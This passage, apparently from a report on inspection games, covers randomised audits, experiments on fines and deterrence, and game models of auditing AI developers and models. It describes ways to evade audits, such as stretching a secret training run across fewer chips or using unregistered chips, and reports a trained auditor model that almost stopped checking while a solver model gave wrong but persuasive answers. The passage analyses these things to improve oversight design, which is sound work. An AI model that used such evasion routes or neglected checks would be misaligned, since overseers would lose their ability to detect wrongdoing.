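A leak is therefore a more likely danger than a firm that breaks the code. Someone who copies a list of visits learns the schedule only for the period it covers, but someone with the seed and the formula can work out every later visit until the agency changes the seed. Rolling dice on the morning of each visit leaves nothing to leak beforehand but makes travel and staffing harder to plan.

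An audit body has more reason to worry about being predicted when it deals with large firms. Each firm has only one agency to study, while the agency may have to understand hundreds of firms. A large firm can also hire former inspectors, compare notes with competitors and analyse years of visits. The agency is unlikely to outguess such a firm, so randomising to secure a draw may well be the best option it can find in the time available. This is Icard's first reason for randomising. Small businesses have fewer resources for studying an inspector, and using their records to choose which ones to inspect may do little harm. However, the vendors of illegal hake ran very small businesses, and they learned to evade predictable visits.

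## How people play inspection games in the laboratory

In the mixed equilibrium, a firm's violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs, so a heavier fine should reduce inspections but not violations. Suppose the payoff of a caught firm in the standard example falls from −40 to −90. A violation is then worth $10(1-p)-90p = 10-100p$, which is zero when the inspection probability $p$ is 0.1. The inspector checks half as often, and firms still violate one time in six. Most people would expect a heavier fine to reduce violations, so experiments that vary the fine are a good test of whether real players follow the equilibrium.

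### The argument that fines do not deter

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this prediction well known in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which compares a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain doesn't depend on who goes out, but police have less reason to patrol when drivers obey the law. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who finds a footprint and realises that he is not alone. He argues that a higher fine may reduce speeding at first, but the police then patrol less, and drivers end up speeding as often as before.

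He applies the same reasoning to regulated industries. An authority that wants fewer violations has to change the payoffs of the agency that monitors firms, because fines and rewards for the firms only change how often the agency needs to inspect. In the standard example, adding 4 to the inspector's payoff whenever a check finds a violation would lower the violation rate from 1/6 to 1/8. A later article by Tsebelis (1990) is titled *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

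Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since a real effect can be hard to detect in crime statistics. For example, as Tsebelis notes, governments may raise penalties because crime is rising.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, object that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Suppose a fixed budget commits the inspector to an inspection rate of 0.15. A violation is worth 2.5 to the firm under the old fine and −5 under the new one, so the heavier fine makes every violator comply. An inspector who can choose and announce the rate deters violations under either fine, but needs only half as many checks under the heavier one.

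Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that, even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if players choose among separate actions and the changes in payoffs are small enough. For example, a large enough cut in the fine removes the mixed equilibrium, because firms then gain by violating even if they are caught.

Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two further models, one with many strategies and one in which neither side has complete information, and reached the same conclusion. But private information can undermine that conclusion. In the earlier example of purification, the inspector's cost varied between 1 and 3 and the firm's gain between 9 and 11. Raising the penalty from 40 to 90 lowers the rate of checks from 21% to 11% and the rate of violations from 11.9% to 10.1%. Inspectors drop their more expensive checks first, and the cheap ones that remain are worth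 making even when violations are rarer. The effect is small, and it disappears as the variation in costs and gains shrinks to zero, the case Tsebelis discussed in 1989.

Other critics questioned the choice of game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argues for a repeated game instead of a single encounter. Repetition might allow a firm to comply in return for being left alone, though an inspector who never checks a firm can hardly tell whether it is complying. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in another paper titled *Crime and Punishment*, find that Tsebelis's result holds only in some games, depending on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using mostly British findings on criminal justice, and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, but less reliably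 than incentives for obeying the law.

### Thieves and inspectors in Leipzig

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a test of the prediction at the University of Leipzig. The 196 subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors, with one inspector for each potential thief.

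For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector lost 5 points for each inspection and received 10 for catching a theft. After round 15, halfway through, the fine rose from 6 points to 25 in the first experiment and fell from 25 to 6 in the second.

A theft was therefore worth $5-6p$ to the thief under the low fine and $5-25p$ under the high one, where $p$ is the chance of an inspection. The equilibrium inspection rate was 5/6 under the low fine and 1/5 under the high one, and the equilibrium theft rate was one half under both. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the 15 round averages.

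| Fine and experiment | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, first | 83% | 48–56% | 50% | 54–66% |
| 6 points, second | 83% | 54–64% | 50% | 64–72% |
| 25 points, first | 20% | 31–40% | 50% | 33–46% |
| 25 points, second | 20% | 42–56% | 50% | 44–52% |

Inspectors checked less when the fine was high, as predicted, but the fall was much smaller than the expected 63 percentage points. Thefts also fell, contrary to the prediction. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical analysis, the fine had a stronger effect on theft than on inspections.

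Subjects were also far from playing best responses, though they did respond partly to the incentives. With a fine of 6 and inspections at about 55%, a theft gained 1.7 points on average, so a thief interested only in points would have stolen every time. With a fine of 25 and inspections at about 40%, a theft lost 5 points on average, yet a third or more of the potential thieves still stole.

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same two effects, also from 196 subjects, and finds that people learn only slowly in this situation. The two papers may describe the same sessions, so they may not be independent confirmations.

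Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, used 200 subjects to test the corresponding prediction for inspectors. In equilibrium, a larger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft and leave the rate of inspections unchanged. Theft fell, but inspections rose. In both cases, players responded to a change in the other side's incentives, as the equilibrium predicts, but also to a change in their own, which the equilibrium rules out.

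An experiment can find that fines work without contradicting Tsebelis. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging compliance*, studied a game in which standard theory predicts that fines deter violations and bonuses for compliance increase them. Such predictions arise when the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses. In the standard example, if the inspector had to pay a bonus of 2 to every compliant firm it checked, it would lose 4 on each such check instead of 2, while its payoff from catching a violation would stay the same. The violation rate would then rise from 1/6 to 2/7. In the experiment, fines were effective, as the equilibrium predicts.

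### Enforcement experiments of 2025 and 2026

*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an online experiment run in the summer of 2025 with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher probabilities cost more. The person who could take the points knew the sanction, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the probability of detection. In some groups a participant chose the sanction, and in others the computer drew it at random.

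Enforcers set higher detection probabilities alongside higher sanctions when a participant had chosen the sanction, the opposite of what Tsebelis's argument would suggest, but detection did not vary with the sanction when the computer had drawn it at random. The groups with random sanctions give the cleaner test of the sanction's own effect, because a person who chooses both the sanction and the detection probability may set both high if they care strongly about deterrence. Only 11 of the 77 groups in which one person chose the sanction and another chose the detection probability had either of the two highest sanctions, so there is little evidence on how enforcers respond to heavy sanctions.

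The experiment also recorded potential takers' beliefs about detection. About a third expected more detection at higher sanctions, another third expected less, and the average belief barely changed with the sanction. Taking nevertheless fell steeply as sanctions rose, by an estimated half, roughly, or more between the lowest sanction and the two highest. Tsebelis's mechanism requires people to expect or discover that detection becomes rarer when sanctions rise, but these subjects played only once and so could not discover it. Enforcers also had no financial reason to pay for detection beyond the minimum, so the experiment is not a direct test of the standard inspection game.

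*How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the inspectors' incentives. Civilians chose between producing and stealing, and police chose between patrolling and investigating. Reprimanding police more harshly for punishing innocent people reduced false punishments and raised civilians' incomes, but did not change the amount of crime.

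Researchers have also put language models into a game with the same structure. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model, the solver, answers a question and another decides whether to audit the answer. In equilibrium, as in Tsebelis's model, a heavier penalty for the solver lowers the rate of audits and leaves the rate of bad answers unchanged. Training changes the models' behaviour only gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training instead of waiting for an equilibrium. They report up to 52% fewer false answers on programming tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison covers the whole reward scheme, so it does not isolate the effect of a heavier penalty.

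### What noisy choice predicts

Rauhut and Junker explain their results by assuming that people choose with some error. They simulated players who learn from experience how often others steal or inspect. When these players always chose the option that looked better, thefts and inspections swung widely, but their averages matched the mixed equilibrium. The simulations reproduced the subjects' behaviour when the whole decision included a random part with about as much weight as the calculated part, but not when random errors were added to the players' estimates of the other side's behaviour. They conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfectly rational. They acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of error assumed, and they found the best weight by fitting the simulations to the same data they wanted to explain.

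A more common model of noisy choice is quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and each side's beliefs about the other's error-prone behaviour are correct. In the logit version, the probability of choosing an option depends on how much better it is than the alternative, multiplied by a precision $\lambda$. In the standard example, checking is better than not checking by $12q-2$, and violating is better than complying by $10-50p$, so

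$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(12q-2)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(10-50p)}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability. As $\lambda$ grows, mistakes become rarer and the rates approach the mixed equilibrium. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution to the two equations is about $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.18$. The heavier fine changes $10-50p$ to $10-100p$, which moves the solution to about $p = 0.46$ and $q = 0.03$.

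| Precision | Checks, old fine | Checks, heavier fine | Violations, old fine | Violations, heavier fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| No mistakes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The heavier fine reduces both checks and violations at every precision in the table, as it did in Leipzig. An inspector who makes no mistakes would stop checking if violations fell below 1/6, so violations have to return to that rate. A noisy inspector only checks somewhat less often when violations fall, so the firm still faces a substantial risk of a much larger fine.

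The same model fits the Leipzig results fairly well. With a precision of 0.1 per point, it predicts a theft rate of 55% and an inspection rate of 51% under the low fine, and 34% and 46% under the high one. All of these fall within the ranges from the first experiment except the 46% inspection rate, which is too high.

None of this gives an inspector a reason to choose noisily. At a precision of 0.1 under the heavier fine, checking is worth −2.22 to the inspector and not checking is worth −0.54. The inspector still checks 46% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.31. An inspector who could stop making mistakes without firms noticing would never check and would lose only 0.54. Firms comply so often in this model because they expect inspectors to keep making unprofitable checks. An inspector can get the same deterrent effect with a smaller loss, about 0.2, by committing to check at a rate just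 above 0.1.

### Choosing inspection dates by judgement

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that each choice is independent of the last, but people's successive choices tend to follow patterns. When psychologists ask people to write down imaginary coin tosses, most switch between heads and tails too often. They avoid long runs, which don't look random but do occur in random sequences. A typical series switches about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. Practice and high stakes don't remove the habit entirely. When Mark Walker and John Wooders studied professional tennis matches in 2001, they found that leading players won about equally often whichever side they served to, as a mixed equilibrium requires, but switched sides too often.

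An auditor with the same habit would rarely visit a firm twice in a row, because a second visit so soon would not feel random. Suppose the auditor visits each firm in a quarter of all months, but the chance of a visit is only 0.05 in the month after a previous one. A firm that notices this can gain 7.5 on average by violating in those months. It complies in the other months, because the chance of a visit is then 0.32. The auditor's expected loss is about 5.35 a month, compared with 0.5 under independent draws at the same overall rate, which would deter every violation.

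The habit of switching sites too often does little harm when inspections are frequent. An auditor who visits one of a firm's two sites every month, and switches sites 60% of the time, still returns to the same site with probability 0.4, twice the probability needed to deter violations. The habit matters most for auditors who can make only slightly more visits than deterrence requires.

An agency can look for the pattern in its own records. With 1,000 firms and independent draws at a rate of 0.25 per month, about 62 firms should be visited in both of any two consecutive months. The auditor described above would visit only about 12 firms in both. Warning auditors about the habit may not help much, since they could overcorrect and create a different pattern. It is safer to use their judgement to estimate which firms are likely to break the rules, and to set the dates with dice or a scheduling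 program like the one at Los Angeles airport.

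## Game models of audits in AI

Several researchers have modelled how often an auditor should check a company that trains AI models, or one of the models themselves. In the four main cases below, an auditor who maximises expected utility has no strict reason to inspect at random. In one, the auditor does best by running a fixed number of tests, and in another the auditor is indifferent. A third doesn't include random inspections. The fourth, a formula for sampling computer chips, assumes a random sample, although a cautious auditor can have a strict reason to draw one.

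### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data. Deleting the stored copy does not remove the data's influence on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning removes this influence without retraining the model from scratch, but it makes the model less accurate, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has done it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models the resulting game between an operator, who runs the AI system, and an auditor, such as a data protection authority.

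The operator chooses how thoroughly to delete, measured by a number $\epsilon$. Compare the model after unlearning with one trained without the deleted data. For every set $H$ of possible models,

$$\Pr(\text{unlearned model in } H) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(\text{retrained model in } H) + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. Here $\delta$ is tiny, so at $\epsilon = 0$ nobody could tell the two apart, while a large $\epsilon$ allows the deleted data to leave a clear trace.

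The auditor chooses the number of tests, $m$. The definition implies that, if false alarms are negligible, even the best test misses the trace with probability $e^{-\epsilon}$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a single test misses it about nine times out of ten. Failing one test is enough for a fine, so $m$ independent tests lead to a fine with probability $1-e^{-m\epsilon}$.

The operator loses $G\eta^2/\epsilon$ in accuracy from deletion, where $\eta$ is the share of the data that people want deleted and $G$ depends on the model. An operator who fails the audit pays a fine $p$ and must then delete to a required level $\epsilon_0$. The auditor keeps the fine, pays $c$ for each test, and prefers a low $\epsilon$.

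Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, which is how Lin and colleagues represent unannounced inspections. The auditor then cannot influence $\epsilon$ and simply maximises fines minus costs, $p(1-e^{-m\epsilon})-cm$. The best number of tests is

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{p\epsilon}{c},$$

provided that $p\epsilon$ is greater than $c$. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the auditor runs a definite, positive number of tests.

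Each extra test adds less to the chance of a fine than the one before, so the auditor does not randomise the number of tests. Running four tests every time brings in more in fines than tossing a coin between two and six, at the same average cost. In the standard example, a firm either complies or violates. It complies if it expects a check, but checking a compliant firm is a waste, so the best responses cycle. In this model, the operator always leaves some trace, so some testing is always worthwhile.

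Lin and colleagues' simulations use a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test, $\epsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $G = 2{,}000$. The table applies these figures to a case where people want 2% of the data deleted and the auditor can only run a whole number of tests. The last column shows what happens if the auditor announces the number of tests first and gives equal weight to money and to a low $\epsilon$.

| | Tests not announced | Tests announced |
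|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 6 | 3 |
| Operator's $\epsilon$ (lower is more thorough) | 0.085 | 0.113 |
| Chance of a fine | 40% | 29% |
| Auditor's fines minus costs | 1.97 | 2.75 |
| Operator's expected loss | 16.8 | 13.1 |

Six tests are strictly better for the auditor than five or seven, given the operator's response. The paper also allows fractional numbers of tests by assuming that the auditor randomises between whole numbers to reach the right average. The fractional answer here is about 6.17, but an auditor facing that equilibrium would strictly prefer six tests to any mixture of six and seven, and so has a reason not to randomise.

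The audits are also predictable. An operator who knows the payoffs can work out that the auditor will run six tests, and is unsure only whether one of them will find the trace. The operator is deterred by this uncertainty, which comes from statistical error in the tests and not from the auditor's choice.

### Announcing the number of tests

Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor always does better by announcing the number of tests. An auditor who moves first can at least announce the equilibrium number and get the same outcome as before. But deletion becomes less thorough whenever the auditor gives enough weight to money relative to compliance, as in the table. In that example, both players gain, but the people who asked for deletion are worse off.

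In the standard example, announcing a rate of checks removes all violations. The result differs in Lin and colleagues' model because the auditor keeps the fines and so has a financial interest in non-compliance, like the auditor whose bonus depended on catching violations. An auditor who cared mostly about thorough deletion would announce more tests than it would run in the unannounced game, and the operator would delete more.

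The announcement also depends on the auditor keeping its word. Once the operator has relaxed to 0.113, the auditor could raise fines minus costs from 2.75 to 3.93 by running seven tests instead of the promised three. The auditor is therefore tempted to check more than it announced, whereas the inspector in the standard example is tempted to check less. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor resists this temptation.

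In Lin and colleagues' simulations, announcing the tests raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the operator's by up to 41%. The paper's headline figures of 2,549% and 75% are larger because they compare announced tests with those of an auditor who ignores how the operator will react, so they do not measure the effect of disclosure alone. The simulations use a small model with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same model may share errors, which would make extra tests less useful than the formula implies.

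Another weakness is that no level of deletion counts as compliant. The operator facing six tests deletes more thoroughly than the required level of 0.1, yet still pays a fine 40% of the time. A real authority would have to decide how much of a trace is acceptable before it could fine anyone for leaving more.

The model's most surprising prediction is that the auditor may run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough deletion more expensive, so the operator deletes less thoroughly and leaves a clearer trace, which takes fewer tests to find. With a fine of 20, the number of tests starts to fall once people want more than about 4.5% of the data deleted. Lin and colleagues see this pattern in China, which has steep fines and introduced rules in 2025 requiring less frequent audits, while some EU countries with milder fines have audited more. This is weak support, since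 China and those countries differ in many other ways, and the high volume of requests in China is expected rather than measured.

### A market for good auditors

Lin and colleagues take the quality of the tests as given, but developing good tests for the most advanced AI systems is expensive. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) ask how a government could pay private auditors to develop them when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

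One model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in high-quality tools, which lower its profit by 1 and detect unsafe development with probability 0.6. An auditor that doesn't invest is low-quality and detects nothing. The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster, and it has to slow down if an auditor catches it. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they choose, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they face a high-quality auditor.

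Bova et al. compare two ways of paying auditors. Under "Adversarial Incentives", the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under "Vigilant Incentives", it pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if it later finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. The table shows an auditor's expected payoff when the payment is 1.2, the value used in their simulations.

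| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Advance payment, high quality | Advance payment, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only with a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A bounty of any size fails because an auditor who deters every violation has none to catch, and so earns no bounty. When companies adapt to the auditor, the advance payment makes investing the better choice for the auditor, as long as the payment is more than the cost of investing, which is 1.

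Auditors and companies in the model occasionally try something new and tend to copy others who earn more, rather than calculating an equilibrium from these payoffs. Bova et al. calculate how much time the two groups spend in each pattern of behaviour in the long run. In the cases that matter, where companies would choose to be unsafe although society would prefer them to be safe, almost no auditor invests under the bounty, while many but not all do under the advance payment. Once companies are safe whatever the auditor does, auditors gain by cutting quality (last row of the table), and unsafe companies can then return.

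The result depends heavily on companies seeing the auditor's quality before they act, which lets them be unsafe only with auditors who won't notice. If they could not see it, a bounty above about 1.67 would make investment worthwhile against companies that were always unsafe. The outcome would then resemble the earlier case of auditors paid by results, with enough violations remaining to give some auditors a reason to invest. The assumption that companies can see quality is plausible, because AI companies probably learn a good deal about an auditor's methods while working with it, though they may not know in advance what a new test can find.

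The advance payment also depends on the government discovering unsafe conduct that the auditor missed, so the government has to monitor AI incidents itself. The payment's benefits were smaller when Bova et al. reduced the number of AI companies in their model to about ten, which may be closer to the number working on the most advanced systems. If the payment is much larger, auditors invest even where the risks are low, and companies that pose little danger have to slow down.

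In this model, every company has an auditor, the detection rate is fixed, and there are no random inspections. It therefore explains why auditors might invest in good tools, but not why they should choose at random when to use them.

### One language model auditing another

Agarwal and colleagues study the game closest to the standard example, but its players are language models in training rather than companies. A solver writes a computer program or declines to answer, and an auditor decides whether to challenge the program. When Agarwal and colleagues say that a reward gives a model an incentive, they mean only that training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

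In their basic game, the solver gets an extra benefit $\Omega$ from a wrong but persuasive answer. It receives $r_A$ unless an audit finds the answer wrong, in which case it receives $r_M$. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for finding a wrong answer, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit, and pays $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm. The equilibrium is

$$p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}, \qquad p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

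With $\Omega = 10$, $r_A-r_M = 50$, $r_{\text{catch}} = 12$, $r_{\text{audit}} = 2$ and no penalty for false alarms, the auditor checks with probability 0.2 and one answer in six is wrong, as in the standard example. This mixture follows from the model, but the auditor is again indifferent between checking and not checking.

Indifference also means that training may not settle at the equilibrium. Training moves each model towards whatever currently earns more, but at the equilibrium a model's options all earn the same, so training does not correct a model that drifts. Suppose each round of training changes the audit rate by one hundredth of the auditor's gain from checking, and the error rate by one hundredth of the solver's gain from errors. Starting close to 0.2 and 1/6, the two rates circle the equilibrium about once every 26 rounds, and each circle is about twice as wide as the last.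 Real training is more complicated, but Agarwal and colleagues cite general results showing that common learning methods can cycle around a mixed equilibrium. They add that there may be no setting of a model's weights that produces the equilibrium probabilities.

The aim of training is to keep the two models close to an outcome with correct answers and few audits. That outcome is not an equilibrium under any fixed rewards in the basic game, so a program adjusts the rewards during training. It chooses among eight sets of rewards, trains both models for a while, measures the results on separate problems and chooses again.

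With Qwen2.5-7B, the solver's rate of wrong programs was 28.6%, compared with 59.8% for the best method with fixed rewards, which is the 52% reduction mentioned earlier. Each method was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance. Part of the reduction comes from the solver declining more problems, but it declined them selectively. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer those problems, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% over all problems. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, it gave fewer wrong answers than a model trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards (57% against 84%) but also solved fewer problems.

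In another run with fixed rewards, the auditor almost stopped challenging the solver as the solver improved. At one point in training it declined to challenge 99.7% of the time, and wrong answers then went unnoticed. The game predicts this behaviour for an auditor that gives up some reward for each check and faces a solver that is usually right, and it happened without any deliberate decision to save effort. However, the result is weak evidence about companies, which can anticipate an auditor's behaviour and change their own before anyone penalises them.

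Agarwal and colleagues also propose that a judge review every answer the auditor flags and, to keep some checking going, each unflagged answer with a fixed probability $\rho$. The draw happens after the solver and the auditor have finished, and is hidden from both. With a perfect judge and the rewards above, a rate just over 0.2 would deter wrong answers even if the auditor never flagged anything. However, Agarwal and colleagues take $\rho$ as given and do not show that the judge, or whoever pays for the judge, would want to follow the rule. A program could carry out the draw reliably, which is easier to arrange than getting a human inspector to visit a firm that is probably compliant.

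The random reviews would also help estimate how often the solver is wrong. Flagged answers are not typical, so a simple average over all reviewed answers would be misleading. Counting each randomly reviewed answer $1/\rho$ times corrects this. If $\rho$ is 0.05, each such answer stands for 20 unflagged ones. The estimate depends on what the judge considers an error, and it varies widely by chance if $\rho$ is very small. It also requires a random draw, because an official choosing in secret might favour certain kinds of answer even if nobody could predict the choice.

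Agarwal and colleagues mention other recent models of checks on AI systems. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) apply the kind of Stackelberg game used for the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, and Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how to audit agents who try to avoid detection. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) consider one person who supervises many AI agents and can check only some of their work. When the agents' confidence is unreliable and they tend to make the same mistakes, checking work at random can be better than checking the work they are least confident about. The supervisor then randomises because their information is poor, not because an opponent might predict the checks.

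### Sampling chips to verify training

A regulator might also want to know whether a company is secretly training a large model. Large training runs need many specialised chips. According to Bova et al., Shavit (2023) sets out the infrastructure and procedure that audits would need to track the computing used in large AI experiments. A regulator who cannot examine every chip has to decide how many to sample.

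Suppose a company has $N$ chips and uses $K$ of them for a forbidden training run. If the auditor picks $n$ chips at random, and examining a chip always shows whether it took part in the run, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^n.$$

The fraction on the left is the share of possible samples that contain none of the $K$ chips. The approximation on the right is good when the sample is a small part of the total.

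If 500 of 10,000 chips took part in the run, an auditor needs to examine 59 chips for a 95% chance of discovering it. If 500 of 100,000 chips took part, the auditor needs to examine about 600. The number depends mainly on the share of chips involved, not on the total.

Deterrence may need a smaller or larger sample than the 59 chips that give a 95% chance of detection. In the standard example, a firm complies if the chance of being caught is above 0.2, so five chips would be enough. But deterring a company that would gain ten times as much from a secret training run as it would lose if caught would take a chance above 10/11, or 47 chips. If examining a chip reveals its part in the run only half the time, the auditor has to replace $K/N$ with $K/(2N)$, and the sample for a 95% chance rises to 119.

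A company could try to hide a run by using fewer chips for longer, such as 50 chips for 1,000 days instead of 500 chips for 100 days. A single sample of 59 chips would then find the run only about 26% of the time. Stretching the run does not help against an auditor who examines one random chip every day, because the auditor makes ten times as many checks during the longer run. The chance of discovery is about 99% in both cases, even if each check reveals only what the chip is doing at that moment.

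The formula assumes that the company doesn't know which chips the auditor will pick. If the auditor always examined the same 59, the company could keep those for permitted work. Choosing the 59 at random, with every chip equally likely to be picked, guarantees a 95% chance of discovery whichever 500 the company uses, and no other way of choosing 59 guarantees more. Chip sampling is therefore a case of deciding where to look, in which a cautious auditor can have a strict reason to randomise. An auditor who maximises expected utility and thinks every chip equally suspect is still indifferent between any two samples of the same size.

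The guarantee also covers only the chips on the auditor's list, so a company with unregistered chips could use those instead. The formula assumes that the auditor examines every chip drawn, even though auditors are usually tempted to skip checks once companies are deterred.

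## Where unpredictability matters in audits of AI developers

Under most of the laws, pledges and proposals of 2026, an AI developer knows when an audit will take place and who will carry it out. This is a weakness only if the developer can use the warning to hide something, which depends on what the auditors examine and how quickly the developer could change it.

### What developers know in advance

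The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the only AI law in the US that requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer therefore knows who will audit it and which duties the audit will cover, and it can largely set the date. However, the audit clause doesn't prevent the auditor from choosing logs and interviewees at random,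 or from arriving without notice if the contract allows it.

In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including the source code. The request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, and the office may open a dialogue with the provider beforehand. A provider cannot predict months ahead whether a request will come, but it has time to prepare once one arrives.

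Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He first proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He said such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was adopting the proposal on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*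 (Amodei, 2026). Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, recommends similar steps. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, each company can presumably decide how much warning it gets of an audit. DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee auditing organisations but developers would still hire them.

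The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level gives more confidence in the auditor's conclusions than the one below it.

- At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system, mostly from the outside, and take the company's statements largely at face value.
- At AAL-2, auditors spend months examining one or more systems and the company's wider practices. They read internal documents, interview staff, sample logs and repeat some of the company's own tests.
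- At AAL-3, auditors stay for several years, monitor the company continuously and can examine any system or decision.
- At AAL-4, auditors try to detect deliberate deception even by a company with large resources. They use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and regular unannounced inspections.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the higher levels not yet feasible. Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, which is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China. They estimate that this level might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

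Companies can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team inside the company that reports to its board. The board approves the team's review plan, typically for the next 12 months. Gomez and her co-authors count predictability as an advantage of annual reviews, since it gives staff a stable routine. They recommend adding quick six- to eight-week reviews after unexpected events, and automated monitoring of controls such as access and logging.

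| Arrangement | When | What | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Once a year, by agreement | A published list of duties, but the auditor can choose the evidence | An auditor the developer hires |
| EU evaluation | Unknown until the request arrives | Stated in the request | The AI Office or its experts |
| Embedded evaluators | All the time | Whatever they choose within their access | A team the developer knows |
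| AAL-1 | Agreed dates | One agreed system, with secret tests | A known auditor |
| AAL-2 | Agreed dates over several months | Samples of systems and records | A known auditor |
| AAL-3 | All the time | Anything | A known lead auditor with many subcontractors |
| AAL-4 | All the time, with surprise visits | Anything | Several independently selected teams |
| Planned internal audit | Up to a year ahead | Listed in the plan | The company's own team, sometimes with outside help |

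### What a developer can change before an audit

Surprise adds little when the conduct being audited leaves records that the developer can't alter. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves usage logs and electricity bills, and a decision to release a model leaves minutes and messages. An auditor who arrives in March can use these records to find out what happened in January, even if the developer expected the visit.

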